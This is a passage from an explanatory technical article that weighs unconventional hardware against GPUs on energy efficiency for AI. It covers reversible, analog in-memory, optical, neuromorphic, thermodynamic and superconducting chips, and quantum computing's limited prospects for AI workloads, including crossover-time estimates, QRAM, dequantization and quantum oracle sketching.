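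The chip was made on an older 22-nanometre process and ran at 500 megahertz. Vaire's simulations had predicted a ratio of about 2. Hannah Earley, Vaire's chief technology officer, told eeNews Europe that the logic was deliberately simple and unoptimised, and that the second chip would aim for competitive performance, power and area. So the 1.41 ratio shows that energy recovery works on a chip with its own power supply, but not that a reversible adder beats the best conventional one.

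Larger savings need much lower speeds. In a simulation by Frank's group at Sandia, a circuit of old 180-nanometre transistors lost only 6.9 attojoules per transistor per cycle, but it ran at 1 megahertz, a five-hundredth of Ice River's speed. The science website FirstPrinciples reports theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times as efficient as ordinary ones, and that Vaire hopes to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028.

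### Amdahl's law

A reversible chip could in principle save energy in all its logic and wiring. Most other alternatives improve only the arithmetic, so their benefit depends on how much of a system's energy goes to arithmetic.

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a job can't save more time than that part takes. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (Aifer, Belateche and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to energy. If a share x of the energy goes to a task that new hardware does s times as efficiently, the whole system's energy efficiency improves by a factor of 1 / (1 − x + x/s).

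Suppose arithmetic takes 30 percent of a system's energy. Hardware that does arithmetic using no energy still leaves the other 70 percent, so the gain is 1/0.7, or about 1.4 times. The table shows how the gain varies with the share of energy that the new hardware affects.

| Energy affected | Ten times as efficient | 100 times as efficient | Free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13% (arithmetic when serving 256 users) | 1.13 times | 1.15 times | 1.15 times |
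| 30% (the example above) | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 47% (arithmetic in Dally's test accelerator) | 1.7 times | 1.9 times | 1.9 times |
| 90% (arithmetic and most data movement) | 5 times | 9 times | 10 times |

The first row comes from the earlier estimate for serving a language model. Even a large improvement in arithmetic alone would barely help there. To make the whole system ten times as efficient, a technology would also have to deal with nearly all the data movement.

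### Analog chips that calculate in memory

Analog in-memory computing deals with part of that limit by doing the calculation where the weights are stored, so they never leave the memory. The chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell and represents each input as a voltage. The current through a cell equals voltage times conductance, so it gives the product of the input and the weight. Cells in a column share a wire, so their currents add up without extra circuitry.

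An analog cell replaces a huge number of transistor switches with a few movements of charge. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* puts the energy of one switch of a modern transistor at 30 to 50 attojoules, and that of a complete digital multiplication and addition at 0.1 to 5 picojoules, thousands of times more.

The rest of the chip is digital, however, so an analog-to-digital converter has to turn every column's current back into a number. *SMART-AIMC* (2026) reports that these converters dominate the array's energy use. *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) explains that once electrical noise limits a converter, each extra bit of precision takes four times the energy, so going from 6 bits to 8 would take 16 times as much.

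IBM has built the best-known examples. One, described in *Nature* in 2023, ran a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights across five chips, with accuracy close to that of ordinary software. Its peak efficiency was 12.4 trillion operations per joule. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* reports that IBM's HERMES chip reaches 9.8 trillion in its fast mode and 2.5 trillion in its more precise mode. It compares HERMES with NVIDIA's H100 at 5.65 trillion, NVIDIA's 8-bit figure with sparsity. Without sparsity the H100 reaches 2.8 trillion, so HERMES is 3.5 times as efficient in its fast mode and slightly less efficient in its precise mode. HERMES is also made on a much older manufacturing process.

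Capacity is a bigger problem. HERMES holds about 4 million weights, so a model with 70 billion weights would need nearly 17,000 of these chips. Denser memory would reduce that number. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) describes an analog array based on flash memory that fits 4.8 million weights into a square millimetre. At that density, the same model would need about 14,600 square millimetres, or 18 chips the size of an H100.

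Language models also multiply the numbers in each user's cache, which must be written to constantly. Rewriting the memory cells that suit analog computing is slow and wears them out, so designers usually leave the cache to digital circuits. Suppose, in the earlier energy estimate, that an analog chip used no energy for the weights and their arithmetic, converters included, and left the cache as it is.

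| Users served together | Energy now (millijoules per token) | Energy with free weights | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6,440 | 150 | about 40 times |
| 64 | 270 | 150 | 1.8 times |
| 256 | 197 | 150 | 1.3 times |

The gain from analog chips is large for a single user but small in a busy data centre, where many users already share each read of the weights. The chips therefore look much more promising for a private assistant in a phone or on a desk than for the data centres that run most AI today.

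### Optical chips

An optical chip represents numbers as the brightness or phase of laser light. A component multiplies a number by dimming the light by a set amount, and a detector adds numbers by collecting several beams. The multiplication itself takes almost no extra energy, and different colours can pass through the same component at once.

But the numbers start and finish as digital data, so the chip needs lasers, modulators, detectors and converters in both directions. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026) concludes that conversion and modulation will dominate the energy use unless the chip reuses each converted number many times. Bigger matrices allow more reuse. A 64-by-64 matrix requires 4,096 multiplications for 64 inputs and 64 outputs, or 32 per conversion, while a 128-by-128 matrix requires 64 per conversion. Higher precision increases the energy use, because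 each added bit doubles a converter's energy in the paper's model. The paper also notes that fetching data from memory often takes more energy than the computation.

Some published results come from very easy tasks. *A 262 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic AI Accelerator* (2025) reports 262 trillion operations per second and 92 percent accuracy at recognising handwritten digits. Ordinary networks have exceeded 99 percent on that test for many years, though the optical chip closely matched a software version of its own small network.

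An optical processor that the American company Lightmatter described in Nature in 2025 is more convincing. It ran the image-recognition network ResNet and the language model BERT at close to the accuracy of digital chips. It performed 65.5 trillion operations per second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, so Lightmatter's processor used more energy per operation.

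Designs that have only been simulated do better. *SKYLIGHT* (2026) estimates 23.7 trillion operations per joule, including the lasers and converters, assuming that the lasers turn 20 percent of their electricity into light. Rubin already reaches about 19 trillion operations per joule at 4 bits, so even this simulated chip would not be far ahead. Optical links between chips may well save energy in data centres whether or not anyone computes with light.

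### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate the way nerve cells communicate. Each artificial neuron keeps its own state and sends a short pulse, or spike, only when that state crosses a threshold. Inactive neurons cause little activity elsewhere, and memory is beside the circuits that use it. The brain's low power use inspired these chips, but the best-known ones use ordinary digital CMOS. They are subject to the limits on CMOS switches, so they can save energy only by switching less often and moving less data.

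Intel's Loihi 2 is rated at 15 trillion operations per joule, and SpiNNaker2, sold by SpiNNcloud, is rated at 6.4 trillion. The next table compares these with the other chips.

| Chip | Type | Trillion operations per joule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100, 8-bit without sparsity | GPU | 2.8 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | GPU | 9.7 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | GPU | 19 |
| HERMES | Analog | 2.5 or 9.8, depending on mode |
| Lightmatter's processor | Optical | 0.8 |
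| *SKYLIGHT* | Optical, simulated | 23.7 |
| SpiNNaker2 | Neuromorphic | 6.4 |
| Loihi 2 | Neuromorphic | 15 |

The precision differs from row to row, so small differences in efficiency mean little. The GPU figures also include the power used by large memories, which the other chips lack. Even so, no chip in the table is ten times as efficient as Rubin. Several looked well ahead of GPUs when they first appeared, but GPUs have improved since then.

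The most impressive neuromorphic demonstrations are in robotics. Researchers in the Netherlands flew a small drone using a vision and control network that ran 200 times a second on the original Loihi chip. Running the network took 7 to 12 milliwatts, but the chip drew 0.94 watts when idle, about a hundred times as much, so the network's figure alone greatly understates the chip's power use.

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* describes small, battery-powered devices as the natural market for neuromorphic hardware. It attributes the slow progress of digital neuromorphic chips mostly to software, because spiking networks are hard to train and few commercial tasks suit them.

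### Thermodynamic chips

A thermodynamic chip uses the random noise that digital circuits spend energy suppressing. Its designers connect the circuits so that noise moves them between possible states and they spend the most time in the states that represent likely answers. Reading the circuits then gives a random sample from those answers, which a digital chip would need many steps to calculate.

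The largest efficiency claim for any of these machines comes from this field. IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026) reports that researchers at the start-up Extropic and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expect some AI computations to use up to 10,000 times less energy. The figure comes from simulations, and a commercial chip seems years away. Hardware tests have been tiny. Normal Computing, the start-up that employs several of Aifer's co-authors, built a circuit of eight connected cells and used it to draw random samples and invert small matrices.

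Amdahl's law is a serious problem here. Today's language models use randomness to choose the next token, but nearly all their energy goes to the matrix multiplications that come first, so a source of random samples that used no energy would save almost nothing. To benefit, developers would have to replace these models with ones that consist mostly of sampling and perform as well as today's. Image generators that start from noise are closer to this design than chatbots are.

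### IBM's Josephson computer

Superconducting electronics has been tried for longer, and at greater expense, than any of these. Superconductors are materials that carry current without resistance at very low temperatures. In 1962 Brian Josephson predicted that current could also pass without resistance through a very thin insulating layer between two superconductors. This structure, now called a Josephson junction, can act as a switch because a small voltage appears when the current exceeds a certain level.

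Juri Matisoo of IBM soon showed that such a junction could switch in less than a billionth of a second. It gave off roughly a thousandth of the heat of a fast silicon gate at the time. IBM cared about heat because it limited speed. Light travels only 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so the parts of a very fast computer have to sit close together, and silicon chips packed that closely would have overheated. IBM planned to fit the central parts of a mainframe into a small block immersed in liquid helium, at about 4 kelvin (−269°C). The block would complete a cycle every few billionths of a second, compared with tens of billionths for IBM's best mainframes at the time.

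The programme ran from the late 1960s until 1983 and employed more than a hundred people at its height. The US National Security Agency provided some of the money. IBM made the junctions from lead alloys, which tended to fail after repeated cooling and warming. Once a junction had switched, it stayed that way until its current dropped to zero. The power supply therefore had to turn off and on in every cycle, which limited the clock to about 1 gigahertz.

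IBM made progress on both problems, but a fast memory proved harder. A superconducting memory cell stores a bit as a current circling in a loop. The loop's magnetic flux equals its inductance times its current, and the smallest flux it can hold is a physical constant. A smaller loop has less inductance, so it needs more current, which makes the cells hard to shrink. The cells also have to be nearly identical, but the current a junction can carry changes steeply with the thickness of its insulating layer, which is only a few nanometres.

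Silicon memory had no such difficulty. A leading chip held 1,024 bits in 1970, and by 1983 manufacturers were introducing chips with 256 times as many. Silicon logic was getting faster too. IBM ended the programme in the autumn of 1983. It expected that solving the memory problem would take about two more years, and that silicon would have removed most of the remaining advantage by then.

Silicon also had a financial advantage because sales of each generation of chips helped pay for the next, while the Josephson computer would earn nothing until its logic, memory, packaging and cooling all worked together. By 2000 Intel was selling a desktop processor that ran at 1.5 gigahertz and needed only a fan to cool it.

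Researchers solved several of the technical problems. Japanese laboratories switched to niobium, a much tougher material, and had small working processors by about 1990. In 1985 physicists in Moscow proposed storing and sending bits as single magnetic pulses, which removed the need to turn off the power in every cycle. But memory is still scarce, and the largest superconducting circuits contain around a million junctions, while a leading GPU has more than a hundred billion transistors.

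The energy needed for cooling also reduces the advantage. Frank's 2005 paper *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing* explains why low temperatures can't get round the thermodynamic minimum. The minimum heat per erased bit is about 75 times lower at 4 kelvin than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would use about 74 joules to remove each joule of heat, and real ones use several hundred.

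*"Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics"* (Amir, 2026) reports on a superconducting memory bit that uses an estimated five times the minimum energy to flip. Its claimed energy advantage over today's chips is a factor of a million, before refrigeration. If removing each joule of heat takes 300 to 1,000 joules, the advantage falls to a factor of between 1,000 and 3,300. That would still be enormous, but it applies to a single bit, not to a complete processor running an AI workload.

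### A slower competitor

Supporters of these technologies reply that a rival now has more time to catch up because silicon is improving more slowly. Silicon was improving extremely fast when IBM gave up and when the reversible chips of the 1990s lost support.

Suppose a new technology is ten times as efficient as today's silicon and takes ten years to bring to market.

| Silicon's efficiency doubles every | Silicon's gain in ten years | Rival's remaining advantage |
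| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 years | 100 times | none (it is ten times worse) |
| 2.7 years | 13 times | none (it is slightly worse) |
| 12 years | 1.8 times | 5.6 times |

The first two rows use the older and newer Koomey rates, and the last uses the pace that Frank and Edwards expect from gates alone. The opening for rival hardware is therefore wide if progress now depends on gates, and nearly closed if chip designers keep finding savings elsewhere. Rival hardware could also use some of those savings. A reversible chip could use 4-bit numbers, for instance, so a fair comparison is closer to the last row than a comparison of whole chips suggests.

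An earlier prediction that reversible computing would soon be worth pursuing was wrong. Frank wrote in 2005 that one reason for ignoring it, that refining silicon further had been easier, was "on the verge of going away". Leading supercomputers then became more than a hundred times as efficient without reversible computing. His case is stronger today, since much of that gain came from design changes that chipmakers can't repeat.

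It is harder to judge how much a lack of money held back the rivals. Frank told Quanta Magazine that government reviewers thought industry should fund reversible computing, while industry had no idea what he was talking about. He left the field for a time and opened an internet café. Aifer and colleagues add that software developed around the available hardware. Today's AI models rely on large matrix multiplications partly because GPUs do them well, so an unusual chip has to compete with GPUs on the operation that suits them best.

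DeBenedictis is less sympathetic. In his account, funders repeatedly paid for reversible chips, and each programme reached the same milestone as the one before. Researchers had identified the weak inductor as a problem by 1993. IBM's superconducting programme had years of funding and a large staff but still failed because of problems with memory. More investment might have produced a useful reversible or analog chip by now, but the history doesn't show that it would have.

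Reversible computing should become easier to judge when Vaire measures its second chip. Science News quotes DeBenedictis as saying that the company is "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. To show an advantage that matters for AI, the chip would have to beat a conventional circuit designed for the same low speed, even after counting the losses in the reversible chip's power supply.

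## What could a quantum computer do for AI workloads?

A quantum computer would be faster only on tasks where someone has found a quantum algorithm that needs far fewer steps, because each of its error-corrected operations would take hundreds of thousands of times as long as a step on an ordinary processor. AI models spend nearly all their time multiplying matrices of ordinary numbers, and no known quantum algorithm does this in far fewer steps once loading the numbers and reading out the result are counted.

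### Exponential and quadratic speedups

The best-known quantum algorithms factor large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption, or simulate molecules and materials. They offer an exponential speedup over the best known classical (non-quantum) methods, whose running time grows exponentially or nearly so with the size of the problem, while the quantum running time grows only as a modest power of that size. Both problems have a special structure. Molecules obey quantum mechanics, and factoring comes down to finding how often a sequence repeats, which a quantum computer can do by making the wrong answers cancel.

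Most problems lack such structure. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm for searching a set of possibilities without knowing anything about them in advance. A classical computer may have to try every combination of a lock with a trillion combinations, while Grover's algorithm takes about a million steps, the square root of a trillion. This quadratic speedup is smaller but applies much more widely. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) lists search, optimisation, random sampling and various areas of machine learning among its uses.

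### The crossover time

A quadratic speedup pays off only on problems big enough to make up for the slow quantum steps. Suppose the quantum algorithm needs M steps of duration t_q, and the classical one needs M² steps of duration t_c:

- Quantum time: M × t_q
- Classical time: M² × t_c
- The two are equal when M = t_q/t_c, and both computers then take t_q²/t_c.

If a quantum step takes 1 millisecond and a classical step 1 nanosecond, M is a million and the crossover time is 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The classical computer finishes first on any smaller problem.

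Most searches are also easy to divide among many classical processors. With S processors, the crossover time becomes S × t_q²/t_c, so 100,000 processors raise it from 17 minutes to 10^8 seconds, or about three years. Six H100s have about that many simple arithmetic units, almost 17,000 each. Dividing a search among quantum computers helps less. If 100 of them each search a hundredth of the possibilities, they finish only ten times sooner, because each one's running time is proportional to the square root of the number of possibilities it searches.

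With an exponential speedup, a quantum computer gets ahead much sooner. Suppose a problem of size n needs 2^n classical steps or n³ quantum steps, with the same step times as before. The quantum computer overtakes one classical processor after about 45 seconds, and 100,000 processors after less than three minutes.

### Crossover times with error correction

Babbush and colleagues at Google estimated how long each step would take on a real quantum computer. They assumed superconducting qubits that make about one error per thousand operations, and the surface code, a standard error-correction method that checks the qubits every microsecond. The most important gate is the Toffoli gate, which does roughly the job of a basic logic gate in an ordinary chip. It takes about 165 rounds of checking, or 170 microseconds. It also uses more than ten qubit-seconds of hardware (the number of qubits multiplied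 by the time), ten orders of magnitude more than the equivalent CMOS circuit, which uses less than a billionth of a transistor-second.

Even a very simple search step would need about 100 Toffoli gates, which would take a quantum computer 17 milliseconds, compared with 33 nanoseconds for the same step on one classical core. The quantum computer would be faster only for searches that take it more than 2.4 hours. Against 3,000 cores, that threshold rises to about a year. Babbush and colleagues note that the quantum computer would probably need thousands of classical cores itself to process its error checks.

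They also analyzed simulated annealing, a practical method that makes random changes to a solution and, as it runs, accepts fewer changes that make the solution worse. For a problem with 512 two-valued variables, one step takes 440 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 7 nanoseconds on a classical core. The table shows the resulting crossover times. The quadratic row uses the known speedup for this method, and the other rows show what a better algorithm would achieve.

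| Speedup | One core | 1,000 cores | 1 million cores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Whether a quantum speedup is quadratic or quartic matters far more than any plausible change in the hardware. But quartic speedups are rare, and Babbush and colleagues could name only a few.

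Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, reached the same conclusion under more generous assumptions about the quantum computer. They imagined one with 10,000 logical qubits, far beyond anything available today, that can operate on all of them at once every 10 microseconds and connect any pair directly. They compared it with a single classical chip with as many transistors as NVIDIA's A100, the GPU before the H100. The A100 performs 195 trillion 16-bit multiply-and-add operations per second, while the imagined quantum computer performs 10,500. At that rate, it would need 77 days to do the arithmetic for one token from a language model with 70 billion weights.

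A quantum computer would therefore have to outperform a classical chip by taking fewer steps. Hoefler and colleagues calculated that, with a quadratic speedup, a quantum computer running a search could overtake the classical chip within a million seconds (about twelve days) only if each step contained no more than a fifth of one 16-bit multiplication.

This budget rules out using quantum search to find the best of many possible answers from a language model. Each step of the search would have to run the model at least once, which takes 70 billion multiplications per token for a model of that size. The last column extends the calculation by Hoefler and colleagues to this case.

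| Speedup | Multiplications allowed per step | Crossover time if each step runs the model for one token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quadratic | 0.2 | 11 billion years |
| Cubic | 45,800 | 48,000 years |
| Quartic | 2.8 million | 800 years |

Hoefler and colleagues also cite a proof that problems without structure allow at most a quartic speedup. They consider quantum computers most promising for problems with small inputs and exponential speedups, especially in chemistry and materials science. All three researchers worked at Microsoft, which, like Google, is developing quantum computers, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain the pessimism in either study.

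### What cheaper error correction changes

With a quadratic speedup, the crossover time falls with the square of the quantum computer's speed. For simulated annealing, Babbush and colleagues calculated a crossover of 880 years against 1,000 classical cores. Gates 10 times as fast would cut that to 8.8 years, 100 times as fast to 32 days, and 1,000 times as fast to 7.7 hours. They thought a larger machine could gain a factor of 10 to 100 in speed by preparing many gates in parallel, which would require many more qubits, but that a factor of 1,000 would probably take a breakthrough.

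Some newer estimates of the crossover time are much shorter. *Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Advantage with the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm* (2025) examines an algorithm for finding values that satisfy a long list of conditions. With expected improvements in error correction and hardware, the crossover time could be as short as 2.94 hours, using 8.88 million physical qubits against all 725,760 cores of a Spanish supercomputer. *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks* (2026) reports that, on the same optimistic hardware, a new algorithm would overtake a classical computer after less than a day, compared with about 1,000 years for the best earlier algorithm of its type.

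The 2025 result depends on better error correction and on an algorithm with a more than quadratic speedup. The 2026 result comes entirely from the algorithm. Neither makes an ordinary quadratic speedup practical. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) cites other studies that reached the same negative conclusion as Babbush and colleagues, and finds that classical machines are still faster and cheaper for Bitcoin's search problem. *Quantum-Accelerated Self-Consistent Field* (2026) accepts the negative conclusion for modest quantum computers but notes that better error correction can change it.

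None of these newer results involves training or running a neural network. Developers train networks by calculating which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and this gives them far more guidance than a blind search would. A quantum speedup over blind search is therefore not a speedup over this method.

### Loading data and reading answers

Many claims about quantum AI rest on how compactly qubits can represent numbers. A group of n qubits has 2^n possible combinations of values, each with its own weight, called an amplitude, so thirty qubits have about a billion. In 2009 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd used this to solve certain systems of linear equations in exponentially fewer steps than known classical methods. Machine learning uses a lot of linear algebra, so researchers soon proposed quantum versions of many of its standard methods.

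Getting a billion ordinary numbers into those amplitudes is difficult. Each quantum gate has only a few adjustable settings, so loading arbitrary numbers takes about as many gates as there are numbers. Getting them out is no easier, because a measurement returns just one of the billion positions and destroys the combination. An algorithm that solves the equations in a few thousand steps is little help if loading the numbers takes a billion. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that their imaginary machine could take in 1 gigabit per second, compared with 10,000 for a GPU. At that rate, it would need about 19 minutes to read 70 billion 16-bit weights once.

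Many quantum algorithms assume a memory called QRAM (quantum random-access memory) to address the loading problem. An ordinary memory receives one address and returns the number stored there. A QRAM would receive a combination of all addresses and return the matching combination of all the stored numbers. The computer would still have to load the data once, but could then use it many times.

No one has built a large QRAM, and the equipment needed to run one may cancel the benefit. In *QRAM*, Jaques and Rattew (2023) distinguish "active" designs, in which outside equipment controls the memory during every query, from "passive" ones, which run by themselves once a query begins. Any cell might be part of the answer, so an active memory with a billion cells needs about a billion operations per query. Running them in parallel keeps the query fast but takes enough equipment to do them all at once.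 Jaques and Rattew point out that the same equipment could often solve the problem just as quickly with a highly parallel classical algorithm. They prove that most of the quantum advantage in linear algebra disappears with active QRAM.

This argument would not apply to a passive QRAM, but every proposal they examined relied on doubtful physical assumptions or fell short in some other way. Later work has looked for compromises. *Resource-state Quantum RAM for Fast and Error-Correctable Queries* (2025) proposes doing the resource-intensive part in advance, in a separate "factory" that can start before anyone has chosen the data, though it still calls building a QRAM a "formidable technological challenge". *From Bits to Qubits* (2026) lists among the most feasible routes a memory with a passive quantum part and ordinary computers beside it to do the heavy computation. Such a memory would still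 need classical hardware that grows with the data, so it is a poor route to AI on far less hardware.

### Ewin Tang's classical algorithm

Even if loading data took no time, some of the exponential speedups would not require a quantum computer. One of the most promising came from an algorithm by Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash for recommending products to customers. It seemed exponentially faster than any classical method. In 2018 Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, found a classical algorithm that came close to matching it.

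The quantum algorithm assumed that the table of customers' ratings was stored in a form that was easy to load into amplitudes. Measuring those amplitudes would give each entry with a probability proportional to the square of its value. Tang saw that the same storage method lets a classical computer pick entries at random with those probabilities. People's tastes follow fairly few patterns, so a modest sample of rows and columns chosen this way is enough to reconstruct the important parts of the table. Most of the quantum algorithm's speedup had come from how the data was stored. Tang and others later extended the idea to several other quantum machine-learning algorithms, and researchers call the process dequantization.

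Kerenidis (2026), in *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning*, argues that people draw too strong a conclusion from this. Dequantization reduces an exponential speedup to a polynomial one, which can still be large, and the new classical algorithms appear to be slower in practice than conventional software that works on the whole table. He is defending his own algorithm, but both points are fair. Dequantization still weakens the case for the quantum version, which now has to beat conventional software with a polynomial speedup. That brings back the problem of crossover times, and the algorithm still needs a QRAM.

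Tang's method works only when a few patterns dominate the data, and it does not cover every system of linear equations. *A Primer on Quantum Machine Learning* (Chang and Cerezo, 2025) describes the evidence as mixed. Quantum methods have measurably helped with data from quantum experiments. For ordinary data, the proven advantages were on contrived tasks, and several advantages on practical problems had been dequantized.

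### An exponential saving in memory

A result from April 2026 considerably strengthened the case for quantum machine learning. In *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) proved that a small quantum computer without QRAM can do some standard machine-learning tasks on ordinary data for which any classical computer needs exponentially more memory. The co-authors include Babbush and McClean, who had made the case against quadratic speedups.

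The proof concerns a computer that receives random examples one at a time and discards each after using it. One task is learning to sort items into two groups, such as positive and negative film reviews, using a weighted sum of their features (for reviews, the words they contain). Another is dimension reduction, which summarises items with many features by a few numbers. With D features, the quantum computer's size grows only as a power of the logarithm of D. A classical computer with a memory of about D^0.99 or less cannot do the task from the same number of examples. If the data keeps changing while the underlying rule stays roughly the same, such a classical computer needs vastly more examples.

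This result would hold even if classical computers had unlimited time, whereas most claims of exponential speedup, including the one for factoring, assume that nobody will find a much better classical algorithm.

The method, called quantum oracle sketching, builds up the effect of a QRAM query from many tiny steps. In the simplest case, the data is a list of N yes-or-no answers, and the aim is to flip the sign of the amplitude at every position where the answer is yes:

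- The computer receives a random position and its answer.
- If the answer is yes, it rotates the amplitude at that position by a small angle, πN/M, where M is the total number of examples it will use.
- Each position turns up about M/N times, so the rotations at a "yes" position add up to about π, which is exactly a change of sign.

Chance makes some positions turn up too often and others too rarely, which introduces a total error of about N/M. The error would be about N²/M for rotations in general, but here each example affects only its own position, so the errors do not build on one another. An algorithm that makes Q queries with a total error of ε therefore needs about NQ²/ε examples. Zhao and colleagues proved that no method can do fundamentally better.

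The method solves the readout problem by extracting a small classical summary instead of all the learned weights. The computer repeats the procedure and measures the result in random ways to produce this summary, which can classify any new item that has few non-zero features and is not too close to the dividing line.

The classical limit comes from a counting argument. Zhao and colleagues construct tasks in which each useful piece of information is scattered over a block of about N examples, so a computer has to remember part of one block while it reads the next. With S bits of memory and M examples, it can carry at most about S × M/N bits between blocks. If a classical computer needs Q_C queries to solve the problem, S must be at least about N × Q_C/M. A quantum computer that needs Q queries uses about N × Q² examples, leaving out the error, and a classical computer given the same number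 needs at least about Q_C/Q² bits of memory. With a quadratic speedup, Q_C equals Q² and there is no memory saving. Zhao and colleagues use a problem that takes a quantum computer a fixed number of queries and a classical one nearly N, so the classical computer needs nearly N bits.

### Tests with fewer than 60 logical qubits

Zhao and colleagues then estimated the saving on real data, including film reviews and gene activity in 68,000 blood cells. To match the quantum method's accuracy, classical algorithms that also process a stream needed about 10,000 times as many units of memory. Methods that store the whole data set needed about a million times as many. The quantum computer would use fewer than 60 logical qubits.

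No one ran the quantum algorithm, even in simulation, because circuits of that size are too hard to simulate. The theory guarantees that the method converges to the same answer as a standard calculation, so Zhao and colleagues did the standard calculation on an ordinary computer and separately worked out how many qubits the quantum version would need. For 50,000 reviews, 100,000 different words and no word in more than 30,000 reviews, their formula gives 54 qubits, and doubling all three numbers adds only three more qubits.

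How much memory a classical computer would need is less certain. The proof uses specially constructed hard cases, and real reviews may be easier. Zhao and colleagues tested several general-purpose streaming algorithms, including two that learn which features to keep, and all of them needed far more memory than the quantum method. But they did not test methods tailored to a particular data set, which they left for later work.

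The comparison counts one logical qubit and one stored number as one unit of memory each. If qubits reduce the units needed by a factor of 10,000 to a million, 60 logical qubits replace 600,000 to 60 million numbers, or 2.4 to 240 megabytes at four bytes each. Any phone has that much memory, and that memory costs far less than 60 logical qubits. The saving would matter only for much larger data sets.

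Time then becomes the obstacle, because the quantum computer has to process at least about N examples. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical computer with enough memory takes a comparable number of steps and may be faster in practice, because its gates are faster. An ordinary computer could store a list of a million answers in 125 kilobytes. For the same list, a rough calculation with the 170-microsecond Toffoli gate gives about 20 gates per example, or 3.4 milliseconds. Building one query with an error of 1 percent would then take about 100 million examples, or four days, and ten queries with the same total error would take about a year.

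A list of 10^15 answers would fill 125 terabytes, and using each answer just once would take about 270,000 years. Many of the rotations can happen in any order, so Zhao and colleagues think they could be run in parallel. That would shorten the time but would presumably take more qubits, which would reduce the hardware saving.

In *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI* (Quantum Frontiers), Zhao writes that 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine built from every atom in the observable universe. He adds that observing this advantage would require a data set and a processing time on the same scale. His more realistic example is a particle collider, which produces data too quickly to store. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva keeps perhaps one collision in 100,000. A quantum computer could in principle learn from every collision, but only if it processed the data as fast as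 it arrived. At 3.4 milliseconds per example, it would handle about 300 a second.

### From linear classifiers to neural networks

Zhao writes that the results "do not yet imply immediate utility" for large language models. The tasks in the proof are linear, meaning the computer only has to find the right weighted sum of the inputs. A neural network alternates weighted sums with non-linear steps, such as setting negative numbers to zero, and without those steps all its layers would be equivalent to a single layer. Quantum gates can only perform linear operations on amplitudes. *Quantum Deep Learning* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that designers usually handle this by measuring the qubits and processing the results on an ordinary computer. Doing this after every layer would bring back the overhead of reading and loading data each time.

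A language model also has to store a lot of information. Holevo's bound, a theorem from 1973, implies that at most n bits can be read out of n qubits. The result from Zhao and colleagues is consistent with this bound because sorting reviews into two groups needs only a small part of the information in the data. But a model that can answer questions about millions of unrelated facts has to store those facts, and they won't fit in 60 qubits.

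An extension may still be possible. Very wide neural networks behave almost like linear models during training, and Zlokapa and two colleagues proposed a quantum method for training them in 2021. But nobody has shown a comparable memory saving for the networks that developers use in practice.

Another approach replaces the neural network with a quantum circuit that has adjustable gates, which developers train much like a network's weights. Large circuits of this kind often have "barren plateaus", where almost every small adjustment makes too little difference to show which changes would improve the circuit. Designers can avoid the problem by restricting the circuit, but Ji and colleagues report that circuits restricted enough to train well are often easy to simulate on a classical computer, which removes the reason for building them.

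Kerenidis proposes a design meant to escape this trade-off. He estimates that simulating one run on a classical computer would take about 10^15 operations, and that training would still work. An H100 GPU can perform about that many 16-bit operations per second, though a simulation would probably need higher precision. A circuit that is hard to simulate isn't necessarily useful, and Kerenidis says that only tests on real data and hardware can show whether his circuits learn anything valuable.

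### Quantum circuits against transformers

*Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues at IBM, 2026) proves that very short quantum circuits can do certain tasks that restricted versions of today's language models cannot.

The first task is a chain of look-ups, in which the number found in one table gives the position to read in the next. The number of layers the quantum circuit needs grows extremely slowly with the length of the input. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, can do the task with a fixed number of layers only if it becomes much wider as the input grows. The second task is to produce random blocks of bits that each contain an even number of ones. Diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once, fail at this task if they have only a fixed number of rounds. They choose the tokens within a round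 independently, so they struggle to make them add up to an even number.

Both tasks are easy for an ordinary computer. In one, it can follow the look-ups one at a time. In the other, it can choose all but one of the bits at random and set the last to make the total even. The proofs therefore expose a weakness of models that must answer in a few parallel steps. The limit on transformers assumes that the model writes out no intermediate reasoning. Today's models usually do, which lets them work step by step, and Arunachalam and colleagues say that a reasonable amount of written reasoning might make both tasks easy. They describe their results as entirely theoretical.

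### A language model on an IBM quantum computer

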